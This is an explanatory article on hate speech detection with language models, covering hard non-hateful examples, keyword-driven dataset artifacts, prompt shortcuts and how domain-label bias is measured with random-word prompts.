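# Word associations, hard examples and label bias in hate speech detection with language models

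## Hate speech classification with language models, and what makes an example hard

Hate speech detection is the automatic sorting of text into hateful and non-hateful. Platforms use it to remove posts or queue them for human reviewers, and social scientists use it to measure how much hate circulates online. The task is hard because people who condemn hate, or who simply talk about their own religion, use many of the same words as people who write hateful text.

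*HATECHECK* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), a set of short test texts for hate speech detectors, gives "No Muslim deserves to die" as an example of clearly non-hateful text. A classifier that only counts words would label it hateful. It stores a weight for each word, based on how often the word appears in hateful text, and adds up the weights. Suppose "Muslim" has a weight of 0.8, "deserves" 0.3, "die" 1.2, "no" −0.1 and "to" zero, and that any total above 1 means hate. The sentence scores 2.2. Replacing "No" with "Every" would reverse the meaning but barely change the total.

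Modern language models can use negation and word order, not just word counts. But they also learned from text in which certain words often appear in hateful contexts, and these associations can still affect how they classify an example.

### How a prompted model picks a label

A language model takes text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. A prompt can turn the model into a classifier. The prompt usually contains an instruction, sometimes a few texts with their correct labels, and then the text to classify, and it ends where the label belongs.

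*Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (Fei, Hou and colleagues, 2023) studies why such classifiers lean towards certain answers. The researchers presented each tweet as the word "Tweet:" and the text, followed by "Label:" and a gap that the model could fill with one of two label names, "neutral" or "hate". In most runs the prompt had no instruction, only eight labelled examples that the researchers drew at random from the training data. Classifying with a few labelled examples in the prompt, without changing the model's weights, is called in-context learning. Prompting with no examples is called zero-shot prompting.

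Write x for the text, C for the rest of the prompt, and y for a label name from the set of allowed names L. The classifier's answer is

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in L} P(y \mid x, C)$$

or in words: of the allowed label names, take the one to which the model gives the highest probability after this prompt and this text.

Suppose x is "No Muslim deserves to die", and the model puts a probability of 0.42 on "hate" and 0.28 on "neutral". The formula ignores the other 0.30, which goes to words that are not label names. Since 0.42 is more than 0.28, the answer is "hate", which is wrong. Shuffling the eight labelled examples, without changing the tweet, might change the probabilities to 0.30 and 0.36, and the answer to "neutral". These numbers are invented, but Fei and colleagues point to earlier work in which changing only the order of the examples changed the results. The formula uses only the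 probabilities, so a general tendency to predict the word "hate" counts as much as evidence from the sentence.

Recent prompts tend to be longer. For their audit of Twitter, *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1 a definition of hate speech, five typical forms of it, and a rule that merely offensive, political or profane posts are not hate. The model had to answer 1 or 0. They ran it at a temperature of 1.0, at which a model picks its answer at random according to the probabilities, so the formula gives the most likely answer, which the model may not return every time.

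The wording of the prompt also matters. *Beyond Fine-Tuning* (2026), a study of comments in Urdu written with Latin letters, also asks the model for a 1 or a 0, but uses 1 for offensive language as well as hate. Its prompt tells the model to judge mixed comments by their "dominant tone", which is little help in classifying a post that quotes an insult in order to condemn it.

The main alternative to prompting is fine-tuning, in which developers adjust the model's weights on a large set of labelled texts until its outputs match the labels. What a fine-tuned classifier treats as hate therefore depends largely on one dataset, including its flaws, while a prompted classifier relies on its earlier training and whatever the prompt adds.

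Fine-tuning still seems to be more accurate than prompting. In *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026), a fine-tuned model with four billion parameters clearly beat zero-shot prompting of the same base model, and the researchers could not find a prompt with labelled examples that matched the zero-shot one. However, a survey, *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), cites benchmark results where labelled examples closed most of the gap. The first study is better evidence because it compares both methods on the same base model, though it covers only one small model. Zero-shot prompting with no tuning or calibration for the data at hand is still common in real-world moderation, according to *xList-Hate* (2026).

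### What counts as hate, and how to count errors

Röttger and colleagues define hate speech as abuse targeted at a protected group, or at its members for being part of that group. Their protected characteristics are age, disability, gender identity, familial status, pregnancy, race, national or ethnic origin, religion, sex and sexual orientation. This is a good working definition, and it excludes "Death to all capitalists" because capitalists are not a protected group. Other researchers define hate speech differently. In *HateDay*, a dataset of 240,000 tweets chosen at random from a single day in September 2022, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) give "Greens are vermin" as an example of a hateful tweet.

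Such choices affect how much hate speech a study finds. HateDay's annotators found 0.7% of tweets hateful on average. In the 2026 audit, which used tweets from the same day but applied Twitter's own policy, the average was 0.29%. The samples differ somewhat, but part of the gap probably comes from the definition.

Once people have settled the true labels, a classifier can go wrong in two ways. A false positive is a non-hateful text that it labels hateful, and a false negative is a hateful text that it labels non-hateful. Here are made-up results for 200 texts:

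| | Output "hate" | Output "neutral" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful texts | 90 | 10 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Non-hateful texts | 50 (false positives) | 50 | 100 |

Recall is the share of hateful texts that the classifier catches (90 of 100, or 90%). Precision is the share of its "hate" labels that are correct (90 of 140, or about 64%). The false positive rate is the share of non-hateful texts that it labels hateful (50 of 100, or 50%). *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services, links a high false positive rate to over-moderation, which silences legitimate speech, and a high false negative rate to under-moderation, which leaves people exposed to abuse.

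The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either of them is low. For the "hate" class in the table it is 0.75. For the "neutral" class, with a precision of 50 out of 60 and a recall of 50 out of 100, it is 0.625. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two F1 scores, about 0.69.

Fei and colleagues score their classifiers by macro-F1, which suits the study of bias well. A classifier that labels all 200 texts hateful would have perfect recall for "hate" and a respectable-looking F1 of 0.67. But its F1 for "neutral" would be zero, which would lower its macro-F1 to 0.33.

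Precision depends heavily on how rare hate is, but the false positive rate does not. If the classifier in the table runs on 10,000 tweets at the audit's rate of 0.29%, about 29 are hateful. It catches 26 of them but also flags half of the other 9,971, so its precision falls from 64% to about half of one per cent. Scores from a balanced test set are therefore a poor guide to precision on a live platform. In the audit, GPT-5.1 reached high recall on real tweets only with very low precision.

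### Hard non-hateful examples

A hard non-hateful example is a text that is not hateful but contains words or phrases common in hateful text. Röttger and colleagues call this "contrastive non-hate", and they wrote theirs as minimal edits of hateful sentences, so that "I love immigrants" stands against "I hate immigrants". The main kinds, with group names filled in where the original has a blank:

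- Counter-speech, which answers or condemns hate, often by quoting it: "You have to stop calling immigrants disgusting."
- Reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use without hostility: a gay man posts "proud to be queer".
- Negated hate, which denies a hateful claim: "Muslims are not a threat to the UK", an example from Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from the Worst*.
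- Harmless profanity: "Sh*t, I forgot my keys."
- Neutral mentions of a group: "We are a group of immigrants."

Negated hate and reclaimed slurs are hard for different reasons. Negated hate can be classified from the text alone, as long as the classifier accounts for the word "not". Whether a slur is reclaimed often depends on who is speaking, which the text may not reveal. Training data can make this worse. *Challenger at MultiPRIDE* (2026), a paper on telling reclaimed slurs from hateful ones, notes that models trained mostly on uses of a slur by people outside the group it targets may treat every use as hostile.

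Counter-speech becomes hard to classify when it repeats what it objects to. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* (2026), a survey, describes a scheme with five categories of counter-speech: facts, denouncing, questioning, hypocrisy and humour. A reply that corrects a false statistic may not contain any hateful-looking words, in which case it isn't hard in the sense meant here.

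The hard examples that Vidgen and colleagues list also include insults aimed at things ("this cup is totally rubbish") and words with an innocent second meaning, as in a complaint about "the black cat down the road". A text that looks hard may still be easy for a given model. The four detectors that Röttger and colleagues tested in 2020 and 2021 all got at least 98% of the harmless profanity right, but none got more than 40% of the reclaimed slurs right.

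Some hateful examples are also hard, such as a remark that slights an ethnic group without using a slur. They produce false negatives, which are a separate problem from a model that labels nearly everything as hateful.

### Three meanings of "adversarial"

Researchers often call hard examples adversarial, and the word covers three different things.

A hard example can be ordinary text that misleads a model without having been written to do so. Among the neutral tweets in HateDay with the highest hate scores, Tonneau and colleagues found many that merely mentioned hate speech, including one asking whether a political scientist had called Ukrainians "subhumans". Image recognition research calls the equivalent images natural adversarial examples, which *Natural Adversarial Objects* (2021) describes as unmodified real-world images that lead models to make serious, high-confidence errors. According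 to *Err on the Side of Texture* (2024), these images probably mislead a model because they contain a texture that it strongly associates with another kind of object. A slur inside a quotation could mislead a text classifier in much the same way.

A hard example can also be text that someone writes on purpose to mislead a model. For *Learning from the Worst*, twenty annotators wrote such texts over four rounds, adjusting their attempts after seeing how the current model labelled them. After each round, the researchers trained a new model on the results. The finished dataset has 41,255 entries, 54% of them hateful. The annotators' texts fooled the first model 54.7% of the time and the fourth 27.7%. Because the annotators were looking for failures, these rates measure how easily a determined person can find a model's mistakes, not how often it errs on ordinary posts.

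In computer security and much of machine learning, an adversarial example is an input that someone has altered very slightly, usually by algorithm, so that a model misclassifies it. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) use the term this way in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*.

The dispute over hard examples and bias concerns both found text and purpose-written text, and Fei and colleagues started it with a brief remark. They observed that people usually check a hate speech model's robustness on non-hateful texts that look hateful, and that models that rely on word associations are likely to misclassify these texts. They also suggested, without testing the idea, that such examples could themselves be a source of domain-label bias, a lean towards one label that appears when a model is given only random words from the test set.

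If a model labels nearly every text in a hard test set hateful, the model may already have been biased toward that label, the vocabulary of the test set may have helped create the bias, or both. How to interpret the bad result depends on which explanation is correct.

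## How models come to link single words with hate

A language model can learn to link a word with hate from its general pretraining text, any labelled posts used to fine-tune it, and the examples in its prompt. The sources overlap. Fei and colleagues took the eight examples in their prompts from a labelled dataset, so a flaw in how that dataset was collected can affect a model that was never fine-tuned on it.

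### Pretraining text

During pretraining, a model learns to predict words from the words around them. If a group's name often appears near insults, the model learns to associate the two. Researchers first measured such links in word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. Words used in similar contexts get similar numbers.

Elsafoury (2023), in *Thesis Distillation*, measured how close neutral words such as "daughter", "gay" and "asian" are to a list of swear words in 15 sets of embeddings. All 15 linked group names with profanity, and the link was significantly stronger for marginalised groups. The strength of the link also varied with the training text. For words about women, embeddings trained on the message boards 4chan and 8chan scored 0.88, compared with 0.29 for a set trained on news. For words about LGBTQ people, however, a set based on Wikipedia scored 0.67,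 slightly more than the message-board set's 0.62.

To test whether more biased models are worse at detecting hate speech, Elsafoury correlated several measures of bias with F1 scores on several datasets, for both embeddings and the language models BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa. The correlations were inconsistent, and Elsafoury calls the result inconclusive, partly because the bias measures have known flaws. Embeddings trained on social media and sites like 4chan were better at detecting hate than those trained on news and Wikipedia. This isn't very surprising, since a detector needs to have seen slurs to recognise them.

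These results are evidence against a simple causal story, but F1 is a poor measure of the harm. A link between "gay" and abuse could help a model catch hateful posts about gay people while causing false positives on harmless ones, and the two effects could roughly cancel out in the F1 score. When Elsafoury measured fairness instead, including gaps in false positive rates between groups, more biased models tended to be less fair. However, bias in the fine-tuning data mattered more than bias from pretraining.

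In *HALTT*, Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026) took a precaution which hints that newer models may also rely on learned word associations. To build a lexicon of everyday words that have become insults, they asked a small model, Qwen3-4B, whether each word had both an offensive and a harmless meaning. They showed it the dictionary definitions but not the word itself, because they expected a model that saw the word to rely on its learned associations instead of the definitions. The precaution doesn't show how large this effect is.

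### Labelled data gathered by keyword search

Hate speech is rare enough that a random sample of posts contains very little of it, so researchers search for it. Most of their strategies rely on lists of known abusive words, according to the survey *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (2020). Whether those words become associated with the hateful label depends on what else is in the dataset and who labels it.

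In *Hidden behind the obvious*, Yin and Zubiaga (2022) counted slurs and swear words in three datasets with the labels "abuse" (which includes hate speech), "offensive" and "normal". The percentages below are calculated from these counts.

| Dataset | Posts with a keyword | Abusive or offensive, among posts with a keyword | Abusive or offensive, among posts without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founta | 32% | 83% | 8% |
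| Davidson | 99% | 84% | 22% |
| AbuseEval | 15% | 72% | 26% |

The difference between the last two columns is roughly what a model can gain by looking only for keywords, and it is largest in Founta. Davidson consists of posts collected by matching a list of slurs, so nearly every post contains a keyword, and a keyword does little to separate hateful posts from the rest. Its annotators were also told not to judge by the words alone. The Founta annotators began with only brief definitions, and labelled at least one friendly, reclaimed use of the n-word as hateful.

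Yin and Zubiaga then fine-tuned BERT on each dataset. The model wrongly flagged harmless posts containing keywords most often on Founta, and much less often on Davidson than on the other two. The datasets differ in other ways too, but one would expect this pattern if the model had learned from its training data to link the keywords with hate.

Keyword search can also lead models to link unrelated words with hate. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, examined a popular Twitter dataset whose creators had searched for topics that attract abuse. One topic was women as football commentators, so "football", "sport" and "commentator" appeared almost only in abusive tweets. Wiegand and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the dataset and ran it on 500 random tweets that mentioned football or sport. It labelled 70% of them abusive, although at most 5%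 were. In another dataset, almost 80% of the 256 mentions of the word "Jew" were in abusive posts.

Ordinary testing hides this problem because the test posts usually come from the same search as the training posts. When Wiegand and colleagues removed 25 topic words from the football dataset, the classifier's F1 fell from 80.5 to 74.7, because part of its score had come from recognising the topic.

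### Should a single word predict the label?

Nobody would defend treating "football" as a sign of hate, but slurs are less clear. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take the strictest possible view. They argue that in any task that requires understanding language, no single word should carry information about the label, because its context can always reverse what it suggests. "Amazing" suggests a good film review, but a reviewer can also write "not amazing", or be sarcastic. With two labels, the condition is

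$$p(y \mid x_i) = 0.5 \quad \text{for every word } i$$

where x_i means that the text contains word i, and y is the label. In a hate speech dataset that met this condition, half of the texts containing "vermin" would be hateful and half would not. Gardner and colleagues call tasks of this kind competency problems, and they call a statistically detectable departure from the condition an artifact.

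They explain artifacts by biased sampling. Imagine someone who collects texts from a source that meets the condition. Whenever a non-hateful text contains a certain word, the collector throws it away with probability r and draws another. All the hateful texts with the word stay, but only a share 1 − r of the non-hateful ones do. The hateful share among the texts with the word is then

$$p = \frac{1/2}{1/2 + (1-r)/2} = \frac{1}{2-r}$$

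The value of p is 0.5 when r = 0, 0.56 when r = 0.2, and 1 when r = 1. Collecting more texts in the same way doesn't change p, since it depends only on r. Gardner and colleagues claim only that the outcome is similar, not that people literally work like this.

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment that deliberately created the extreme case, where one word perfectly predicts the label. The researchers kept only restaurant reviews that were positive and mentioned "ambiance", or were negative and didn't mention it. A model trained on these reviews learned to predict a positive label whenever "ambiance" appeared.

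To find artifacts in real data, Gardner and colleagues compute

$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

Here n is the number of texts that contain the word, p̂ is the share of them with a given label, and p₀ is the share expected without bias, which is 0.5 for two labels. The result is the number of standard errors between the two shares. They tested 28,000 words at once, so some would look suspicious by chance. To allow for this, they set a strict threshold, which works out at about 5 standard errors.

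Suppose "immigrants" appears in 90 texts of a balanced dataset, and 50 of them are hateful. The hateful share is 0.556 and the standard error is 0.053, so z is about 1.05, well below the threshold. Now suppose the dataset is a hundred times larger, and the word appears in 9,000 texts, 5,000 of them hateful. The share is the same, but the standard error is only 0.0053, so z is about 10.5 and the word counts as an artifact. The bias is the same in both cases (r = 0.2), but the small dataset has too few texts to detect it. To cross the threshold, a word needs a hateful share of about 76% if it appears in 90 texts, but less than 53% if it appears in 9,000.

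Weak links like these can still influence a model. Gardner and colleagues gave single words as the entire input to models fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On the larger of two datasets, words strongly linked to a label raised its probability by 8 to 15 percentage points compared with weakly linked words. On the other, about a hundredth the size, the effect was only 2 points. They concede that single words are unnatural inputs and that a model may treat the same words differently inside a sentence.

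A slur is, however, evidence of hate, and someone who knew only that a post contained one would be right to be suspicious. For this reason, *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) leaves words in a hate speech lexicon out of its list of artifacts. Gardner and colleagues also accept that "amazing" is useful for classifying film reviews accurately, but they object that it gets in the way of testing whether a machine understands the reviews.

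Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, shows that the strict condition almost never holds. Even in a toy grammar for short restaurant reviews, every phrase is uninformative about the label only if exactly half the reviews with each label contain negation and the food is unrelated to the verdict. He suggests also checking whether changing a word would change the label. If reviewers like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" predict praise in "the pizza was amazing". But replacing "the pizza" with "the movie" keeps the review positive, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" does not.

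This is a better guide for hate speech, where "football" is like "pizza", a slur is more like "amazing", and group names are somewhere in between. Under the definition Röttger and colleagues use, replacing "immigrants" with "capitalists" can turn a hateful sentence into a non-hateful one, but replacing one protected group with another should make no difference.

Even when a keyword is good evidence of abuse, it makes a bad rule if nothing else in the post can override it. In the Founta data, a rule that flags every post with a keyword as abusive or offensive would be right for 83% of the posts it flagged, and would wrongly flag only 8% of all normal posts. On a test set made up entirely of harmless posts with such keywords, the same rule would be wrong every time. A classifier can therefore score decently on ordinary posts and fail completely on hard ones. A good classifier would raise its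 estimate of hate when a post contains a slur, and lower it again if the rest of the sentence condemns the slur.

Balancing how often each word appears with each label doesn't reliably stop a classifier from relying on single words. Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) tested this in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, using datasets such as one where "nobody" occurs in 2,368 sentence pairs labelled as contradictions and only 13 with another label. They gave rare combinations of word and label more weight in training, which balanced thousands of words at once. The resulting models were somewhat less biased, but still clearly favoured the labels each word had originally appeared with most. This is probably partly because the reweighting strengthened the links between word pairs and labels, so the models could still learn much of the old pattern.

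### Examples in the prompt

A model can also pick up a word association from a handful of examples in its prompt, without any training. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*. They chose one label and ended each prompt example that had it with a trigger, which was either a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut." Most of the prompts had four examples. A model could then learn the task from the meaning of the texts or learn that the trigger goes with the label.

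To tell which, they built an anti-shortcut test set by adding the same trigger to test texts with a different label. A model that ignores the trigger should do about as well as before, while one that relies on it will give the wrong label. Here are the results on a dataset of offensive and non-offensive posts, for four sizes of OPT, a family of language models:

| Parameters | Accuracy on the original test set | Drop with a trigger word | Drop with a trigger sentence |
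|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 73.2% | 5.4 points | 29.2 points |
| 2.7 billion | 75.1% | 3.5 points | 20.2 points |
| 6.7 billion | 77.1% | 11.2 points | 25.1 points |
| 13 billion | 80.1% | 15.2 points | 32.2 points |

On film reviews, the larger of two GPT-2 models fell from 63% to 22%, far below the 50% that guessing would give. Adding the trigger only to the prompt, or only to the test texts, made little difference, which is good evidence that the models learned the link from the prompt. The table omits the two GPT-2 models because they labelled every post in the dataset offensive even without the trigger.

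Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on shortcuts, and the trend is real but uneven. Performance fell less for the model with 2.7 billion parameters than for the one with 1.3 billion in the table above. On product reviews, the trigger sentence reduced performance least for the largest OPT model.

When a prompt had eight examples, planting a trigger in one did more damage than planting it in four. This may matter for ordinary prompts, where any word that occurs in only one example also coincides perfectly with a label, creating many accidental triggers. Most of these are probably much weaker than the planted ones, since triggers in random positions did the least harm and longer prompts generally reduced the effect.

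These models are small and old. Later work mostly supports the finding about size. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024), a survey, reports that larger models are often more prone to shortcuts from both pretraining and the prompt. This may be because larger models are better at learning from examples in general. *The Few-shot Dilemma* (2025) cites earlier work in which large models followed examples that contradicted what they had learned in pretraining, while small ones couldn't. The same ability would help a large model follow carefully chosen examples, but also accidental patterns in careless ones.

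*Spurious Prompts* (2026) examines whether irrelevant text can steer a model without relying on the labels of examples. The researchers searched for irrelevant prompt text that would steer a model towards a particular answer option or an even number, for instance. The text they found often worked better than a direct instruction. The effect was clearest in the Qwen family, where it seemed to grow with the model's capacity. Irrelevant words can therefore still steer newer models, but text found by a deliberate search is a much harsher test than a random tweet, so the results give little indication of how often an ordinary prompt has this effect.

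### Words that change their meaning

An association can be accurate when a model learns it and wrong a few years later. "Gammon", a word for ham, has become a political insult in Britain. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022, without giving them examples. GPT-4o did best overall, but its F1 for hateful posts fell from 0.76 in the first year to 0.60 in the last, while its F1 for non-hateful posts stayed at about 0.74. Most models got worse on hateful posts and better on non-hateful ones. Di Bonaventura and colleagues suggest that the models rely on older associations and miss newer ones.

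Part of this decline probably occurred because hateful posts became a smaller share of the data. FLAN-T5-small, a small model, detected no hateful posts. If it labeled every post non-hateful, its scores imply that about 50% of the posts were hateful in 2017 and 29% in 2022. A classifier that catches 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 30% of the others would match GPT-4o's scores on the 2017 data. With the same error rates on the 2022 data, its F1 would be 0.63 for hateful posts and 0.79 for non-hateful ones. GPT-4o scored slightly below both, so it did get worse, but most of the fall in its F1 for hateful posts could have happened without any change in the language.

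A second experiment by Di Bonaventura and colleagues avoids this problem. They replaced a word in each of 341 sentences with a recently coined one, keeping the meaning the same. Six of the 20 models changed their label more than 10% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 9% of the time. Scores on four standard hate speech tests, including HateCheck, didn't predict which models would perform well on new words or later posts. The correlations were mostly negative, but with so few models none was clearly different from zero.

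Retraining on recent posts solves only part of the problem, because words usually keep their old meanings when they gain new ones. The 19 words in Franzese and colleagues' lexicon have a total of 73 neutral senses and 44 derogatory ones. One of their examples is "snowflake", which is now an insult but still appears in weather reports.

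## What domain-label bias is and how it is measured

A model that has learned to link a word with hate can misjudge a text containing that word. If a dataset is full of such words, these links can push the model towards giving nearly every text the same label. Fei and colleagues define label bias as any undesirable preference for one label name over another. They distinguish three kinds, which come from the label name alone, the prompt and its examples, and the words of the texts to be classified.

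### Three kinds of label bias

Vanilla-label bias is a preference for a label name that doesn't depend on the prompt or the text. One possible cause is how common the name is in pretraining text. Fei and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-3 predicted topic labels with common names more often than those with rare names. But frequency can't be the whole explanation. In *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, Guo and Yuan (2026) examined 14 cases where a model gave most texts the same label and one label name was at least 2.5 times as common as the other. The model favoured the more common name in only seven.

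The length of a label's name also affects predictions. Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the probability of a longer name is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose a model gives "hateful" a probability of 0.4, "not" 0.5, and "hateful" after "not" 0.7. "Not hateful" then has a probability of 0.35, lower than that of "hateful", even though "not" was the more likely first word. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025), in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, found that Llama 3.1 heavily over-predicted short topic labels such as "Health" and "Sports" for this reason. Fei and colleagues largely avoided the problem by using one-word label names.

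Context-label bias comes from the prompt. Models tend to favour the label that is most common among the examples, or the one that comes last, and the wording of the template can also affect the answer. In *Beyond Performance*, Reif and Schwartz (2024) tested unbalanced examples on 197 two-label tasks. With eight examples in the prompt, label bias rose noticeably only when at least seven of them shared a label.

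Domain-label bias comes from the vocabulary of the task. Fei and colleagues imagine a model that classifies medical descriptions as "sick" or "healthy". Most such descriptions are about people with health problems, so common medical words are probably linked more strongly with "sick" than with "healthy" in pretraining text. The model may then lean towards "sick" whenever a text sounds medical, even if it describes a check-up that found nothing wrong. Similarly, a model may lean towards "hate" whenever a tweet sounds like an argument about immigration.

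### Measuring the bias with random words

To separate the effect of the vocabulary from the effect of what the texts say, Fei and colleagues give the model random words. The procedure for a dataset of tweets is as follows:

1. Pool the words of all the tweets, without using their labels.
2. Draw words at random from the pool until the string is as long as the average tweet.
3. Put the string in the prompt where the tweet would go, and read the probability of each label name.
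4. Repeat with new strings and average the probabilities.
5. Do the same with strings of random English words, and compare the two averages.

A string might read "women border the your stop all back", which has no meaning to classify, so a model without label bias should give the labels similar probabilities. The label prior is the average probability the model gives each label name on such strings. Fei and colleagues found that 20 strings were enough for a stable estimate, and that a pool made from 50 texts was large enough.

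The English strings serve as a control. They have the same length and appear in the same prompt with the same label names, so vanilla-label and context-label bias should affect both averages in a similar way. What remains is the effect of the dataset's words:

$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{y \in L} \left| P(y \mid \text{random English}) - P(y \mid \text{random in-domain}) \right|$$

Here L is the set of label names, and "in-domain" words are words from the dataset. The measure is 0 if the dataset's words don't change the label prior, and 1 if they move all the probability from one label to another. The factor of ½ is needed because the sum counts every shift twice, once for the label that gains probability and once for the label that loses it.

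Fei and colleagues' main example is TweetEval-hate, a dataset about hate against immigrants and women in which the two classes are nearly balanced. GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, had no preference between "hate" and "neutral" when it was given random English words, which means about 0.5 for each. On random words from the tweets, the prior was 0.95 for "hate" and 0.05 for "neutral". The bias is therefore about

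$$\frac{1}{2}\left(|0.5 - 0.95| + |0.5 - 0.05|\right) = 0.45$$

which is close to the maximum of 0.5 for a model that starts out without a preference.

GPT-J was just as one-sided on the real tweets. With eight labelled examples in the prompt, it called most of the tweets hateful, and its macro-F1 averaged 32.8%, about what it would have scored by labelling everything hateful. Changing the examples had almost no effect on the score, which had a standard deviation of 1.2 points across five prompts.

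### Results on 24 datasets

Fei and colleagues measured the bias on 24 datasets. Ten were sentiment or topic classification tasks, and four were inference tasks, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. The other ten were what they call detection tasks, such as finding hate, offensive language or irony. Detection tasks had the largest domain-label bias and inference tasks the smallest. Sentiment and topic tasks mostly had little, but the bias was much larger for financial statements and poems, which they point out come from rare domains, than for film reviews.

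They had added some of the detection datasets because detection tasks tend to have a large bias. The average over all 24 datasets is therefore weak evidence of how common the problem is in general, but this doesn't undermine the comparison between types of task.

Results from five models largely agreed on which datasets were affected. Four were versions of GPT-3, with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters, so some agreement is expected. The fifth, GPT-J, comes from a different developer, and its agreement with the others suggests that the bias reflects something common in large collections of English text, not a quirk of one model.

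On the datasets with the largest bias, GPT-J rarely did better than chance. Tweets labelled for irony and for offensive language were partial exceptions, with average macro-F1 scores of about 60% and 59%, but both scores varied by 10 points or more with the choice of examples. Using more examples or a larger model did not reliably help. GPT-3 averaged 51.5% across these two datasets and TweetEval-hate with no examples, 47.4% with eight and 48.0% with sixteen.

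Detection tasks may be harder than classifying film reviews, so poor scores alone don't show that the bias caused them. Better evidence is that domain-context calibration, a correction based on the same random words, helped most where the bias was largest.

A small domain-label bias does not guarantee good performance. On WNLI, one of the inference datasets, GPT-J had a macro-F1 of 33.5% with each of five prompts, so it almost certainly gave every sentence pair the same label. Since the domain-label bias on WNLI is small, the dataset's words had little effect on this result. The cause must be something else, perhaps the label names or the template.

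### The role of the word "hate"

The measure depends on the label names as well as the texts. To test the effect of the names, Fei and colleagues ran GPT-J on TweetEval-hate with three pairs: "neutral" and "hate", "favor" and "against", and the meaningless "X" and "Y". They compared corrections based on random English words with those based on random words from the tweets. If the tweets' vocabulary shifts the label prior, the two corrections should give different results.

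They did so only for "neutral" and "hate". With the other label names, the choice of words for the correction made little difference, so there was little or no domain-label bias. Since the tweets were the same in every case, the bias must come from the link between their words and the word "hate", not from the tweets' words alone. This is good evidence that GPT-J was not classifying the random strings as hateful in some general sense. If it had been, we might expect some of the same bias with "against".

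Without correction, GPT-J did better with the less relevant label names. After correction, "neutral" and "hate" gave the best results, and "X" and "Y" beat "favor" and "against". This may be because the word "hate" brings in useful knowledge along with the bias. With "X" and "Y", the model has to infer the task from eight examples.

This result came from one model on one dataset, and it is unclear how it applies to current prompts. In the 2026 audit of Twitter, GPT-5.1 answered 1 or 0, and neither digit has an obvious link with words about immigrants. But the prompt defined 1 as hate speech, which could bring the association back. Reif and Schwartz found that bias was usually lower on tasks with interchangeable labels, such as "A" and "B", but still substantial. Most of those tasks were multiple-choice questions, where "A" stands for a different answer each time, so they are only a rough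 guide to a hate speech prompt in which 1 always means hate.

### What the measure leaves out

Random strings have no meaningful word order, so the measure can't show whether a model would handle negation correctly in a real sentence. It can also miss associations with whole phrases or topics. Fei and colleagues acknowledge that they focus on words and that topic and gender could bias a model in other ways.

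Taking absolute values also removes the direction of the shift. A model whose prior moved from 0.5 to 0.95 for "neutral" would have the same bias of 0.45 as GPT-J, but would miss hateful posts instead of flagging harmless ones. And because the measure is a difference, a model that gives "hate" a probability of 0.95 on both kinds of random words has a domain-label bias of zero, despite its strong preference for that label.

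Even when the direction of the bias is known, we can't tell from the measure how many mistakes a model makes on each class. Two models could both give "hate" a prior of 0.95, and so have the same domain-label bias, but have very different false positive rates. One might respond strongly enough to the content of real tweets to recognise most harmless ones, while the other labels every tweet hateful.

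### BiasScore and the spread of accuracy

Reif and Schwartz wanted measures that would also work after a correction. Fei and colleagues' measure doesn't, because their correction uses the model's output on the same kind of random words. Reif and Schwartz therefore replaced the random words with real texts that they had set aside, and the English control with an even split between the labels:

$$\text{BiasScore} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{y \in L} \left| \bar{P}(y) - \frac{1}{|L|} \right|$$

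P̄(y) is the average probability the model gives label y, taken within each true class first and then across classes so that a common class doesn't dominate. Suppose a model gives "hate" an average probability of 0.8 on hateful texts and 0.6 on non-hateful ones. The overall average is 0.7, which is 0.2 away from an even split, so the BiasScore is 0.2. A perfect and fully confident classifier would give 1 and 0, which average to 0.5, so its BiasScore would be zero.

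BiasScore captures the combined effect of label names, prompt and vocabulary, so it can't show how much of the bias is domain-label bias. It can also hide a serious problem. If a model gives "hate" 0.55 on every text, its BiasScore is only 0.05, but it labels everything hateful. For this reason, Reif and Schwartz also measure how unevenly accuracy is spread across the classes, with the relative standard deviation, or RSD:

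$$\text{RSD} = \frac{1}{\text{acc}} \sqrt{\frac{1}{|L|} \sum_{i=1}^{|L|} (\text{acc}_i - \text{acc})^2}$$

Here acc_i is the accuracy on texts whose true label is i, and acc is the accuracy on all texts. If a classifier gets 90 of 100 hateful texts right but only 50 of 100 non-hateful ones, its overall accuracy is 0.7 and the accuracy for each class differs from that by 0.2, so RSD is 0.2 / 0.7, or about 0.29. A classifier that labels all 200 texts hateful has an RSD of 1. RSD needs only the final labels, not the probabilities. Like the bias formula, it doesn't show which label the classifier favours, because swapping the two accuracies would give the same value.

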